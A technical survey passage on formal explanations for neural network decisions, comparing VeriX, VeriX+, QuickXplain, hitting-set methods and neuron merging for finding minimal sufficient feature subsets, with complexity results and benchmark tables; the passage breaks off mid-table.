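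VeriX's main addition is a way to choose the order in which it tries to free features. It changes each feature alone and measures how far the network's confidence in its decision drops. The change is either deletion, which sets the feature to zero, or reversal, which turns a value v into the maximum minus v. VeriX then tries to free the features from least to most sensitive. Freeing a feature with little influence should use up little of the margin, which leaves room to free more features later.

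On MNIST, with ε at 5% of the pixel range, the sensitivity order gave subsets of 181 pixels on average, while a random order gave 294. For each of the first ten test images, the sensitivity order also almost always gave a smaller subset than 100 random orders did. The gain was much smaller on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), where the subsets averaged 357 pixels instead of 384 at ε = 0.5%. The sensitivity order was slightly slower on both datasets.

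The score is uninformative when deletion or reversal leaves a pixel unchanged. Deletion does not change a pixel that is already black, which is why *VeriX* uses reversal for MNIST, where most of the background is black. Reversal does not change a pixel that is exactly mid-gray. Both can also change a pixel by much more than ε, so the score may measure the network's response to a change outside the perturbation region.

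### VeriX+: an order based on bounds

*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a successor called VeriX+. VeriX+ lets each feature vary alone by up to ε and uses bound propagation to calculate a lower bound on the predicted class's score. If the bound is high, no allowed change to that feature alone can lower the score much, so VeriX+ tries to free the features with the highest bounds first. Computing the bounds is fast compared with the search, since each feature needs only one bound calculation and many can run in parallel.

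The table compares the two systems on the first 100 test images of each dataset, excluding images for which the decision holds with no pixels fixed. FC stands for a fully connected network and CNN for a convolutional one. The value of ε was 5% for MNIST and 1% for GTSRB and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Each entry shows the average number of pixels in the subset and the average time in seconds. The last two columns use the bound-based order with two different search methods, which the next part explains.

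| Network | VeriX | VeriX+, binary search | VeriX+, QuickXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FC | 186.7 / 92 s | 179.5 / 28 s | 179.0 / 32 s |
| MNIST, CNN | 105.7 / 439 s | 100.8 / 42 s | 100.6 / 47 s |
| GTSRB, FC | 529.4 / 615 s | 333.6 / 150 s | 333.4 / 196 s |
| GTSRB, CNN | 569.0 / 1,898 s | 355.8 / 251 s | 355.3 / 330 s |
| CIFAR-10, FC | 588.9 / 438 s | 465.8 / 239 s | 465.7 / 317 s |
| CIFAR-10, CNN | 664.8 / 1,617 s | 553.5 / 371 s | 552.8 / 482 s |

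The paper's headline figures are a 38% reduction in subset size on GTSRB and a 90% reduction in time on MNIST, both for convolutional networks. Nearly all of the reduction in size comes from the new order, and most of the time saved comes from the new search. On MNIST, the new order made the subsets only 4 to 5% smaller. In their earlier version of the paper, Wu and colleagues speculated that VeriX's subsets for MNIST were already close to the smallest possible.

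All these networks are tiny by the standards of verification. Each has only 20 ReLUs, because the convolutional layers have no activation function. The GTSRB networks distinguish the ten most common types of sign and are 86% and 90% accurate.

VeriX+ also ran on two small transformers. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the average subset shrank from 20 word tokens to 15. Those averages cover only reviews longer than 500 tokens whose explanations had fewer than 50 tokens, so they don't describe a typical review. The other transformer estimated an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a camera image, and its explanations shrank from 150 pixels to 91.

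### Fewer checks per explanation

The deletion algorithm always makes m checks for an input with m features. Many consecutive checks succeed, especially early on, so VeriX+ saves time by testing features in batches.

The binary search splits the features into two halves, keeping their order, and tries to free the whole first half at once. If the verifier proves this is safe, one check has replaced hundreds. If not, the search splits that half again and continues until it reaches single features. It then does the same with the second half, while everything it has freed so far stays free.

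With a complete verifier, the batch search returns the same subset as the one-at-a-time search. If a batch can be free, any part of it can be free too, so the slower search would have freed each of its features. If the batch cannot be free, the slower search would have kept at least one of its features, and splitting the batch identifies which.

QuickXplain, which Ulrich Junker published in 2004 for constraint problems, also works in halves but may not follow the feature order. If it can't free the whole first half at once, it next tries to free the second half while keeping the first fixed. If that succeeds, it leaves the second half free and then returns to the first.

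In the small network, with the order 1, 2, 3, the halves are {1,2} and {3}. Binary search and QuickXplain both first try to free features 1 and 2 together, and the check fails. Binary search then searches that half, frees feature 1 and returns {2,3}, like the deletion algorithm. QuickXplain instead frees feature 3, then tries to free feature 1, which fails, and feature 2, which succeeds. It returns {1}, a smaller subset than the other two methods find with the same order.

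The number of checks depends on how many features have to stay fixed. The table gives the counts for the two extremes, with the figure for an MNIST image in parentheses.

| Search | Every feature can be free | Every feature must stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | m (784) | m (784) |
| Binary search | 2 (2) | k(m) (1,295) |
| QuickXplain | ⌊log₂ m⌋ + 1 (10) | 2(m − 1) (1,566) |

The function k follows the splitting. It starts from k(2) = 2 and k(3) = 4, and then

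k(2m) = 2k(m) + 1 and k(2m + 1) = k(m + 1) + k(m) + 1.

In a mixed case, QuickXplain can take more than the 2(m − 1) checks that Wu and colleagues call its worst case. Their pseudocode takes five checks on the small network above, while the formula gives four.

Most images need far fewer checks than these upper figures. With the bound-based order, QuickXplain made 437 checks per image on the fully connected MNIST network and 211 on the convolutional one, against 784 for the one-at-a-time search. It barely reduced the number on the convolutional CIFAR-10 network, where it made 985 checks for an image of 1,024 pixels. Subsets there contained nearly 500 pixels, so large batches rarely passed the check.

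De Palma and Urban found that binary search can even be slower than testing features one at a time. On a convolutional network with 230,000 ReLUs, where the explanations for MNIST contained more than half of the pixels, binary search took 9,165 seconds per image and the one-at-a-time search took 7,980.

Two earlier ways of saving checks did worse in the VeriX+ experiments. Huang and Marques-Silva had adapted QuickXplain to neural networks, but their version tests some single features even though earlier checks already determine the result. Given the same order, it returned subsets of the same size as VeriX+ but needed 577 checks instead of 437.

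The other is dichotomic search, which *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) describes. It uses binary search to find the next feature in the order that cannot be free, fixes that feature, then repeats the search. According to the paper, this should be faster than the one-at-a-time search if the final subset is much smaller than the whole input. Wu and colleagues measured between six and nine checks for every pixel in the final subset. At that rate, dichotomic search needs fewer checks than the one-at-a-time search on MNIST only for subsets of roughly 100 pixels or fewer. It needed fewer on the convolutional network, with 557 checks for 86 pixels, but more on the fully connected one, with 1,203.

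These counts understate the work, because one check can take up to nine solver queries. Querying the strongest rival class first saves queries only when a check fails, since a successful check has to rule out every rival. It still cut the time on the convolutional CIFAR-10 network by 36%, from 1,617 seconds to 1,034, before any other change, and the time on the fully connected MNIST network by 12%.

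QuickXplain's extra flexibility mattered less with a better order. For the fully connected GTSRB network, it reduced the subsets from 529 pixels to 485 with VeriX's sensitivity order, but only from 333.6 to 333.4 with the bound-based order, where it took 31% longer than binary search.

### How much a good order is worth

De Palma and Urban compared the orders independently, with their own search program and a different verifier. They tested FC-50x2, a network with two hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, on the first 100 GTSRB test images with ε = 0.1. VeriX's order gave subsets of 852 features on average, and VeriX+'s order gave 290. VeriX+'s order was also faster, taking 26 seconds per image instead of 117.

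This is a much larger gap than Wu and colleagues found on the same dataset. The two experiments used different networks, and ε was ten times as large here. VeriX's score does not depend on ε, so it may become a worse guide as the region grows, but the experiment does not isolate that cause. The gap was smaller on the other datasets with the same network, at 94 features against 77 on MNIST and 311 against 223 on CIFAR-10.

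De Palma and Urban also proposed an order that ranks features by a lower bound on the margin, which the verifier has to prove positive. VeriX+ instead uses a lower bound on the score of the predicted class. With bounds from α-CROWN, the margin-based order reduced the CIFAR-10 subsets from 223 features to 204, made almost no difference on GTSRB, and increased the MNIST subsets from 77 to 102. Replacing α-CROWN with simple interval bounds, which are usually looser, brought the MNIST figure back down to 83, so a more accurate score for each feature does not reliably produce a better order.

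One reason is that all these scores test each feature with everything else fixed, while the search checks whether a feature can be freed in addition to those already freed. In the small network at (1,1,1), setting any one feature to zero lowers A's score by 1, so VeriX's sensitivity is the same for all three features, as is the lower bound that VeriX+ uses. A program that broke the tie by feature number would try to free feature 1 first and return {2,3}, although the search could have returned {1}.

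### A circular requirement

Boumazouza and colleagues object that the approach is circular, because choosing a good order requires knowing which features matter, and the explanation was supposed to reveal that. VeriX and VeriX+ address this by starting from a score for each feature's importance, the kind of output that saliency methods produce and that formal explanations were meant to improve on.

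The circularity does not affect the proof. Any order, even a bad or random one, gives a sufficient subset, and with a complete verifier that subset is also minimal. The order determines which of the many minimal subsets the user sees, and no verifier checks that choice.

This matters most when someone reads an explanation to see which features it leaves out. Suppose the small network decides loan applications and x1 is a feature the lender should not use. If the lender puts x1 first in the order, the algorithm frees it and returns {2,3}. The certificate is correct and the subset is minimal, yet x1 alone is enough to determine the decision. A user who wants to know whether the network can rely on x1 should put it last, so that the algorithm tries to free every other feature first.

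## How far a minimal subset can be from the smallest one

At (1,1,1), the small network has one minimal subset with one feature and another with two. The gap can be much wider in a larger network. Suppose there are 784 inputs, as many as an MNIST image has pixels, and

h = ReLU(x2 + x3 + … + x784 − 782)

score of A = x1 + h

score of B = 0.5

When every input is 1, h is 1 and the network chooses A. Fixing x1 alone is sufficient, and so is fixing the other 783 features. None of those 783 can be left out, because A's score falls to 0 when x1 and any one of them are both 0. This decision therefore has one minimal subset with 1 feature and another with 783.

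The deletion algorithm returns the larger subset only if it tries to free x1 first. The chance of that is 1 in 784 if the order is random, but a program that tried the features in numerical order would always return the larger subset.

A decision can also have thousands of minimal subsets of the same size. Suppose a network adds up 16 votes, each between 0 and 1, and chooses A if the total exceeds 7.5. If all 16 votes are 1, any eight of them form a minimal subset, which gives 12,870 minimal subsets. All are also minimum, and each vote appears in exactly half of them.

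A reader who sees only one minimal subset cannot tell these situations apart, and may draw a wrong conclusion from a correct certificate. Someone who saw the 783-feature subset might conclude that the decision depends on nearly every input, although a single input is enough to guarantee it. Someone who saw eight of the 16 votes might conclude that the other eight matter less, although all 16 play the same role.

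### The complexity of finding a minimum subset

Complexity theory usually studies a search problem through a yes-or-no version of it. Here the question is whether a decision has a sufficient subset of at most k features. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) classified the complexity of this question for several kinds of model with true-or-false inputs.

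| Model | Is this subset sufficient? | Is there a sufficient subset of at most k features? |
|---|---|---|
| Network with no hidden layer | in P | in P |
| Decision tree | in P | NP-complete |
| ReLU network | coNP-complete | Σ2p-complete |

The classes have the following meanings:

- P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, which means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size.
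- NP contains the problems where every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.
- coNP contains the problems where every "no" has such a proof. For sufficiency, the proof is a counterexample.
- Σ2p contains the problems that would be in NP if an algorithm could get the answer to any NP question in a single step.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it.

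The minimum-subset problem belongs to Σ2p because it asks whether there is a subset of a given size such that the decision holds for all values of the free features. A subset can serve as proof of a "yes", but checking that proof is itself coNP-complete.

As the decision tree row shows, checking a subset is easy for a tree, but finding the smallest one is still NP-complete because there are so many subsets to choose from. Even an instant verifier would therefore not solve the whole problem for neural networks. The deletion algorithm would find a minimal subset with one check per feature, but finding a minimum subset can take exponentially many checks, as Ignatiev and colleagues point out.

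The problem is easy for a network with no hidden layer because each feature makes its own contribution to the score, whatever the others do. An algorithm can rank the features by contribution and test the top k. (Additive networks, which sum separate functions of each feature, share this advantage.)

### A weaker guarantee is harder to optimize

In the worst case, finding a small subset that preserves the decision with high probability is harder than finding one that preserves it for every input. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) considers subsets that preserve the decision with probability at least δ when the free features take random true-or-false values. It proves that determining whether such a subset exists with at most k features is NP^PP-complete for any δ from ½ up to, but not including, 1.

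PP is the class of problems that ask whether more than half of all possible assignments satisfy a condition. NP^PP contains the problems that would be in NP if an algorithm could answer a PP question in one step, and it includes all of Σ2p. The extra difficulty comes from counting, because one counterexample is enough to refute a strict guarantee but is almost no help in determining a probability.

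Much of this difficulty disappears if the algorithm only has to distinguish subsets that reach δ from subsets that fall below δ − γ, and may give either answer in between. Random sampling can then do the check. By the paper's formula, 2 ln 3 / γ² samples, or 220 for γ = 0.1, give the right answer at least two times in three.

Finding a subset close to the smallest one remains hard even with this tolerance. Returning all d features gives a subset at most d times the size of the smallest one. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor of d^(1−α) for any α above 0, so none can guarantee a result much better than returning every feature.

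Bassan and colleagues proved that, for neural networks, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a sufficient subset within a bounded factor of the smallest size unless P = NP. Under the strict definition of sufficiency, this follows from the case where the smallest sufficient subset is empty. Any multiple of its size is still zero, so the algorithm would have to return the empty set. It would then be deciding whether the network ever changes its decision, which is coNP-complete. This argument depends on a special case and doesn't show that subsets of 50 or 100 pixels are hard to approximate.

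Under the probabilistic definition, even a minimal subset can be hard to find. Bassan and colleagues cite a proof that finding one is NP-hard for decision trees. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) instead accepts subsets from which no single feature can be removed without losing sufficiency, even if removing several at once might preserve it. For decision trees, an algorithm can find these subsets in polynomial time.

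### What the worst case means in practice

Assuming the complexity classes are different, these results rule out an algorithm that is fast on every network, but they don't show that any particular trained network is hard to explain. Barceló and colleagues list their focus on the worst case as a limitation, and Wäldchen and colleagues say that applications rarely need the exact smallest subset.

The approximation results show that no fast algorithm can guarantee a subset close to the minimum size on every network. A program can still find a sufficient subset for one decision and then prove that it is, say, at most 20% larger than the smallest. The proof needs a lower bound on the size of every sufficient subset, which contrastive subsets can provide.

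### Contrastive subsets and hitting sets

A subset of the features is contrastive if changing only features in that subset can change the decision. In the small network at (1,1,1), {1,2} is contrastive because the decision changes at (0,0,1), and {1,3} is because it changes at (0,1,0). {2,3} is not contrastive, since the decision is always A while x1 is 1, and no single feature is contrastive either.

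Every sufficient subset contains at least one feature from every contrastive subset. Otherwise, all the features of some contrastive subset would be free to vary, and the decision could change. Conversely, any subset that contains at least one feature from every contrastive subset is sufficient, because if it were not, the features outside it would form a contrastive subset with which it shares no features.

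A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each set. The minimal sufficient subsets are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive subsets, and the minimum ones are the smallest hitting sets. For {1,2} and {1,3}, the minimal hitting sets are {1} and {2,3}, and the smallest is {1}. The relationship also holds in reverse, so the minimal hitting sets of {1} and {2,3} are {1,2} and {1,3}.

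Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues proved this duality for explanations of classifiers in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020), building on Raymond Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faults.

In one of the paper's examples, a decision tree predicts whether a user will read or skip an item. The user skips long items, reads short items in new threads, and reads short follow-ups only if the author is known. For a short item in a new thread by a known author, the tree predicts "reads". The paper gives length and thread as the only minimal sufficient subset.

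There is a second explanation, however. The minimal contrastive subsets are {length} and {thread, author}, so the minimal hitting sets are {length, thread} and {length, author}. {length, author} is sufficient because the user reads every short item by a known author. It is easy to stop after finding one explanation, even with four features and a tree small enough to read by eye.

Finding the smallest contrastive subset is also easier in theory than finding the smallest sufficient one. Barceló and colleagues proved it NP-complete for ReLU networks. The problem is in NP because running the network on an altered input is enough to confirm that the decision changes.

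### Computing a minimum subset

In their 2018 paper, Ignatiev and colleagues used hitting sets to compute minimum subsets for neural networks. Their algorithm keeps a list of contrastive subsets, which is empty at first, and repeats three steps:

1. Find a smallest set of features that hits everything on the list.
2. Ask the verifier whether this set is sufficient. If it is, return it.
3. Otherwise, take the counterexample and add the features that it changed to the list.

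The set it returns is minimum because every sufficient subset has to hit everything on the list, and no smaller set does.

For the small network, the first candidate is the empty set. Suppose the verifier returns the counterexample (0,0,0), which changes all three features and so adds {1,2,3} to the list. The algorithm may then try {2} and get the counterexample (0,1,0), which adds {1,3}. If it tries {3} next, the counterexample (0,0,1) adds {1,2}. Feature 1 is the only feature in all three sets, so the algorithm tries {1}, and the verifier proves it sufficient on the fourth query.

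Unlike the deletion algorithm, this one has no valid explanation until its last step, but the size of its current candidate is always a lower bound on the size of the smallest valid explanation.

Step 1 is NP-hard, but *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that modern optimization solvers can handle it in practice. The paper also notes that computing contrastive subsets and finding a hitting set for them is often more efficient than searching for a minimum subset directly.

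Ignatiev and colleagues gave the program 1,800 seconds per dataset, and it found a minimum subset for every input in nine of their 12 tabular datasets. On those nine, the minimal subsets from the deletion algorithm were between 2% and 32% larger on average. The gap was widest for the congressional votes, where minimal subsets averaged 4.6 votes and minimum subsets averaged 3.5. With the mixed-integer solver, a minimum subset took about two to nearly 50 times as long to compute as a minimal one, and the slowest took 39 seconds. For MNIST, the program found no minimum subset within an hour.

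On the same nine datasets, minimum subsets contained 52.6% of the features on average, and minimal subsets contained 58%. The paper calls the overall advantage of minimum subsets "questionable", which seems fair for these tiny networks, though the averages could hide individual decisions where the two sizes differ widely.

### Bounding the gap from both sides

Bassan and Katz combined the two approaches for image classifiers in a method designed to run two processes in parallel. One shrinks a sufficient subset, whose size is an upper bound on the minimum, and the other collects small contrastive subsets to raise a lower bound. If the sufficient subset has seven features and the lower bound is five, it is at most 7/5 times as large as the smallest one.

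To compute the lower bound, the program first tests each feature individually. It lets that feature vary, holds the others fixed, and uses the verifier to check whether the decision can change. These queries are fast because only one input varies. A feature that can change the decision alone must be in every sufficient subset, so each such feature adds 1 to the bound.

The program then tests pairs of the remaining features. Every sufficient subset must contain at least one feature from each contrastive pair. Finding the fewest features that hit every pair is a classic problem called minimum vertex cover. If we draw each feature as a dot and each pair as a line between two dots, the task is to choose the fewest dots that touch every line. The lower bound is

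number of contrastive single features + size of the minimum vertex cover of the contrastive pairs.

The two numbers can be added because the pairs contain none of the single features already counted. The small network has no contrastive single features, and feature 1 covers both pairs, so the lower bound is 1. If deletion returns {2,3}, the program can prove only that this subset is at most twice the minimum size. If deletion returns {1}, the subset's size equals the lower bound, so the program has proved that {1} is minimum.

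Bassan and Katz computed the cover with a fast greedy algorithm, which can return up to twice as many features as necessary, so only half the size of its cover can safely count towards a lower bound. Testing all 306,936 pairs of pixels in a 784-pixel image takes a long time, but the bound is valid even if the program stops partway.

The bound can be very weak. In the network that adds up 16 votes, changing the decision requires freeing at least nine votes, so no single feature or pair is contrastive. The lower bound is therefore 0, although the smallest sufficient subset has 8 features. Testing larger groups would eventually raise the bound, but the number of groups grows rapidly with their size.

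The upper bound comes from the deletion algorithm. Its traversal order uses importance scores from LIME, a saliency method that fits a simple model to the network's responses to altered inputs. Bassan and Katz added three shortcuts:

- The program keeps every contrastive single feature without another query. Once it frees one feature of a contrastive pair, it also keeps the other.
- It uses repeated binary searches, like the dichotomic search described earlier.
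- After finding a counterexample, it holds the features it has already freed at their values in that counterexample, and then frees each remaining feature alone. If the decision can change, that feature has to stay fixed. These queries are fast because they again vary only one input.

### Results on digits and clothing

Bassan and Katz tested the method on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale images of clothing. They used one network for each dataset, both with hidden layers of 30 and 10 neurons. The MNIST network classified 96.6% of images correctly, and the Fashion-MNIST network classified 87.6% correctly. They ran the Marabou verifier on one processor core, with a limit of one hour per image.

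The paper compares its method with a reimplementation of the 2018 deletion algorithm that uses the same verifier and the same LIME order. On MNIST, the new method settled 40.4% more pixels on average, and its subsets were 9.7% smaller at the time limit. The introduction describes the first result as "often running 40% faster", but the figure measures the number of pixels settled, not the time taken to finish.

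After an hour, the subsets were on average at most 1.61 times the minimum size on MNIST and at most about 1.2 times on Fashion-MNIST (the paper gives both 1.19 and 1.23). The true ratios may be smaller, since the minimum can be larger than the lower bound used to calculate them. Only 16% of the MNIST searches finished, so most of those subsets were not yet provably minimal.

The choice of images probably raised the lower bound. For each dataset, Bassan and Katz selected the 100 images on which the network was least confident, because unclear decisions most need explaining. When the margin is small, it is more likely that a single pixel can change the decision, and every such pixel raises the lower bound. For confident decisions, the provable gap could be much wider.

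### Bundles of pixels

Hundreds of scattered pixels are hard to interpret, so Bassan and Katz also grouped neighboring pixels into "bundles" with an image segmentation algorithm. Every pixel belongs to exactly one bundle, and the search fixes or frees whole bundles. The pixels in a sufficient set of bundles are themselves a sufficient set, so the guarantee is just as strong. But a minimal set of bundles may not be a minimal set of pixels, because a bundle that must stay fixed can contain pixels that could be freed.

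| Dataset | Search over | Finished within an hour | Average time | Provable ratio to the smallest pixel subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | pixels | 16% | 3,264.5 s | 1.61 |
| MNIST | bundles | 100% | 115.3 s | 5.13 |
| Fashion-MNIST | pixels | 100% | 140.8 s | 1.23 |
| Fashion-MNIST | bundles | 100% | 119.6 s | 1.62 |

Grouping pixels into bundles made the MNIST search about 28 times faster, but the provable ratio more than tripled. Part of that increase may come from a weaker lower bound on the size of the smallest sufficient subset. If freeing a whole bundle can change the decision, every sufficient subset must include at least one of its pixels, so the bundle adds only 1 to the bound however many pixels it contains. The ratios to the smallest possible set of bundles were 1.49 for MNIST and 1.15 for Fashion-MNIST.

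Bassan and Katz found the bundle explanations easier to understand. They judged this by inspecting examples themselves and did not test it with other readers.

### Listing and combining many subsets

Another way to avoid seeing only one minimal subset is to list them all. Ignatiev and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the duality made it possible to design the first algorithm for this. One general method, borrowed from the analysis of contradictory constraints, repeatedly picks a set of fixed features not yet ruled out and sends it to the verifier.

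If the set is sufficient, the program shrinks it to a minimal sufficient subset and rules out every set that contains that subset. If not, the program fixes more features as long as the decision can still change. The features that remain free form a minimal contrastive subset, and the program rules out every set that shares no features with it. When no sets are left, the program has a complete list of both kinds of minimal subset.

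The time needed to list all the minimal subsets depends on how many there are. The network with 16 votes has 12,870 minimal sufficient subsets and 11,440 minimal contrastive ones, and each takes at least one query. Image classifiers can have far more, and each one takes longer to find. VeriX+ took 28 seconds to find one subset for its fully connected MNIST network. At that rate, finding 1,000 would take almost eight hours, and the list might still be incomplete.

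Decision trees are a partial exception. According to *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021), an algorithm can list all the minimal contrastive subsets for a tree's decision in polynomial time, but not all the minimal sufficient subsets.

The program can find the features that all minimal subsets share without listing the subsets. A feature is in every minimal subset exactly when freeing it alone can change the decision. If freeing it alone cannot change the decision, the remaining features are sufficient, so they contain a minimal subset without it. The program therefore needs only one fast query per feature, and the result doesn't depend on the order in which it checks them.

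Finding the features that appear in at least one minimal subset is harder. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) defines the set of these features and reports that an algorithm can test membership in polynomial time if the classifier is a truth table. A truth table for m true-or-false features has 2^m rows, so this only helps for classifiers with very few features.

For larger models, the duality offers a partial shortcut. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states that a feature is in some minimal sufficient subset exactly when it is in some minimal contrastive one. In the loan example, the lender should not use x1. The minimal contrastive subset {1,2} is enough to show that x1 plays a part in the decision, even if the lender presents only {2,3}. Showing that x1 plays no part would be much harder, because an auditor would have to prove that no minimal contrastive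 subset contains it.

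## Proving sufficiency on a simplified network

Every search described so far queries a verifier that analyzes the full network, and these queries take longer on larger networks. A program can instead run the queries on a simplified model, provided that the model's outputs always enclose the network's real outputs.

The simplified model gives each class a range of scores instead of a single score. The real network's score for that class must lie within this range for every input in the perturbation region. A subset is sufficient for the simplified model if the bottom of the predicted class's range is above the top of every other class's range. The predicted class then also has the highest score in the real network, because the real scores lie within the ranges, so the subset is sufficient there too.

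If a proof fails on the simplified network, the features may still be sufficient for the original one. The original network's scores may never cross even if the simplified network's ranges overlap, so a counterexample from the simplified network may be spurious. A search that used only the simplified network would still find a sufficient subset, but it might keep features that it could have freed.

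In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan and colleagues simplify the network by removing neurons. Boumazouza and colleagues go further in *FAME* by replacing the network with one linear function for each rival class.

### Merging neurons

The following network has two inputs between 0 and 1:

u = ReLU(x2 + 0.2)

v = ReLU(x2)

score of A = x1 + u

score of B = v

At (1,1), A scores 2.2 and B scores 1. Both ReLUs are always active, so the margin is x1 + 0.2. It never falls below 0.2, so the empty set is sufficient.

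To simplify this network, a program can delete u and v and use their ranges instead. When x2 is free, u lies between 0.2 and 1.2, and v lies between 0 and 1. The scores become

score of A = x1 + [0.2, 1.2]

score of B = [0, 1].

With x1 fixed at 1, A scores at least 1.2 and B at most 1, so {1} is sufficient for both networks. If x1 is also free, A could score as little as 0.2, and the proof fails. So {1} is minimal for the simplified network, although the real one needs no fixed features. The simplification loses precision because the separate ranges don't capture how u and v rise and fall together.

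Bassan and colleagues took their way of merging neurons from Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*. Neurons in the same layer go into one bucket if their output ranges all lie within a tolerance δ of a common value. The program deletes the neurons in the bucket and corrects the bias, or constant term, of each neuron n in the next layer:

new bias of n = old bias of n + sum over deleted neurons j of (weight from j to n) × (range of j)

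The new bias is a range that covers everything the deleted neurons could have contributed. Narrow ranges add little error, so the best neurons to merge are those whose outputs barely change when the free features vary. Sigmoid neurons, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, often behave this way because, for any given image, many of them output values close to 0 or 1, and small changes to the image hardly affect them.

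The ranges depend on which features are free, so the program builds a new simplified network for each query. Tailoring the network to one region allows much larger reductions. Ladner and Althoff note that an earlier method, which grouped neurons by their behavior on a whole dataset, had to keep 80–90% of them to give formal error bounds.

### Refining the network until each feature is settled

Bassan and colleagues deal with spurious counterexamples by refining the simplified network, which means putting some of the merged neurons back. For each feature in the traversal order, their algorithm does the following:

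1. Build a simplified network for the query that frees this feature along with those already free.
2. If the verifier proves sufficiency on the simplified network, free the feature and move on.
3. Otherwise, run the counterexample through the real network. If the decision changes, keep the feature and move on.
4. If the decision does not change, put some neurons back and return to step 2.

In the experiments, the simplified network starts with 10% of the neurons, and each refinement adds another 10% until the full network is restored. Queries get harder as more features become free, so the search for each new feature starts at the last network size that worked.

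In the example above, suppose the program tries feature 2 first and frees it on the simplified network. It then tries feature 1 and gets the counterexample (0,1). The real network still predicts A there, by a margin of 0.2, so the program puts u and v back. The verifier can now prove that the margin is always at least 0.2. Feature 1 becomes free as well, leaving the empty set.

The algorithm returns the same minimal subset as plain deletion if both test the features in the same order. It frees a feature only after finding a proof that holds for the real network, and keeps one only after finding a real counterexample. If it finds neither, refinement eventually restores the whole network, and the query becomes the one plain deletion would have made. As with plain deletion, the subset is guaranteed to be minimal only if the verifier is complete.

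The program also has to settle each feature before it tries the next one. If it first tried every feature on a coarse network and then retried the unsettled ones on a finer network, the final subset would still be minimal, but it could be a different subset.

### How much time merging saves

Bassan and colleagues compared their algorithm with plain deletion on three image classifiers. The MNIST network is fully connected and has seven hidden layers of 200 sigmoid neurons each. The other two are convolutional, with ReLUs for CIFAR-10 and sigmoids for GTSRB. For the color images, each pixel counts as one feature, so the program fixes or frees its three color channels together.

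| Dataset | Time, deletion | Time, merging | Reduction | Time limit | Pixels at limit, deletion | Pixels at limit, merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 208 s | 122 s | 41% | 100 s | 409 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 36% | 1,000 s | 449 | 308 |
| GTSRB | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 56% | 10,000 s | 502 | 231 |

Merging produced the smaller subsets in the last column because it is faster, not because it finds better explanations. With enough time, both methods would return the same subset. Plain deletion typically needed about twice the time limit, so it often stopped partway, leaving every untried feature fixed.

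The speed-up comes from faster queries. On the GTSRB network, a query took 1.9 seconds on average with 10% of the neurons and 15.7 seconds with 90%. The program settled most pixels on the coarser networks.

Refinement contributed very little on CIFAR-10. A version that always used 90% of the neurons reached 311 pixels within the time limit, almost the same as the 308 with refinement. On MNIST, the best fixed size was 50% of the neurons, which gave 286 pixels, while refinement gave 204.

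Merging also seems to help less on some ReLU networks, where it made the subsets reached by the time limit only 14% smaller on MNIST and 17% smaller on GTSRB. The comparison with the sigmoid networks is rough because the ReLU runs had shorter time limits, but saturated sigmoid neurons are the ideal case for this kind of merging.

According to Bassan and colleagues, merging helps much more on bigger networks with more nonlinear neurons. Their evidence is mixed. On a small sentence classifier with few nonlinear neurons, merging only reduced the time from 0.71 to 0.66 seconds. But on three CIFAR-10 networks of increasing size, it saved 29%, 25% and 29% of the time, so the relative gain didn't grow with size.

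They also explained decisions of a network that guides a taxiing aircraft, taking 36 seconds on average, compared with 8,815 seconds reported for VeriX. The two systems use different verifiers, so this gap does not measure how much merging contributed.

The perturbation regions in these experiments were small, with ε set to 0.01 for MNIST and GTSRB and 0.001 for CIFAR-10. *VeriX* used 0.05 for MNIST. Larger regions make the explanations much bigger and slower to compute. On MNIST, raising ε from 0.007 to 0.012 increased the average subset size from 59 to 219 pixels and the computation time from 53 to 110 seconds.

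Bassan and colleagues suggest that the sequence of shrinking subsets gives users a more detailed view of the decision. In one example, the program could free the red border of a traffic sign using only 10% of the neurons. This shows that the border was easy to free, but not that it was unimportant to the network. Early queries are easy regardless, because the program tries the least sensitive pixels first, while most of the image is still fixed.

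### Freeing many features with one bound

Merging makes each query faster, but the search still needs at least one query per feature. FAME can free hundreds of features after a single bound calculation.

A program cannot do this by checking the features separately, because features that are safe to free alone can be unsafe to free together, as in the three-input network from earlier sections. Boumazouza and colleagues point out that a program can still check in parallel for features that must stay fixed, since any feature that would allow a counterexample when freed alone has to stay fixed.

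To free a group of features safely, FAME adds up the harm that each of them could do. For each rival class i, CROWN provides a linear function that is never below f_i − f_c, the rival's lead over the predicted class c:

f_i(x′) − f_c(x′) ≤ w_i · x′ + v_i

Let base_i be the value of this function at the original input. Let gain_ij be the most that feature j can add to it by moving to either end of its allowed interval. The certificate for a group F of features is

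Φ(F) = max over i ≠ c of ( base_i + sum over j in F of gain_ij ).

If Φ(F) is at most 0, no other class can score higher than the predicted class when only the features in F vary, though at exactly 0 the bound does not rule out a tie. The gains can be added because the bound is linear, so each feature's effect on it does not depend on the others.

In the three-input network, A's score is x1 + h and B's is 0.5, so B's lead is 0.5 − x1 − h. CROWN can use either of two lower bounds on h over the full range of the inputs:

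| Bound on h | Upper bound on B's lead | Base at (1,1,1) | Gains of features 1, 2, 3 | Φ({2,3}) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h ≥ 0 | 0.5 − x1 | −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | −0.5 |
| h ≥ x2 + x3 − 1 | 1.5 − x1 − x2 − x3 | −1.5 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 |

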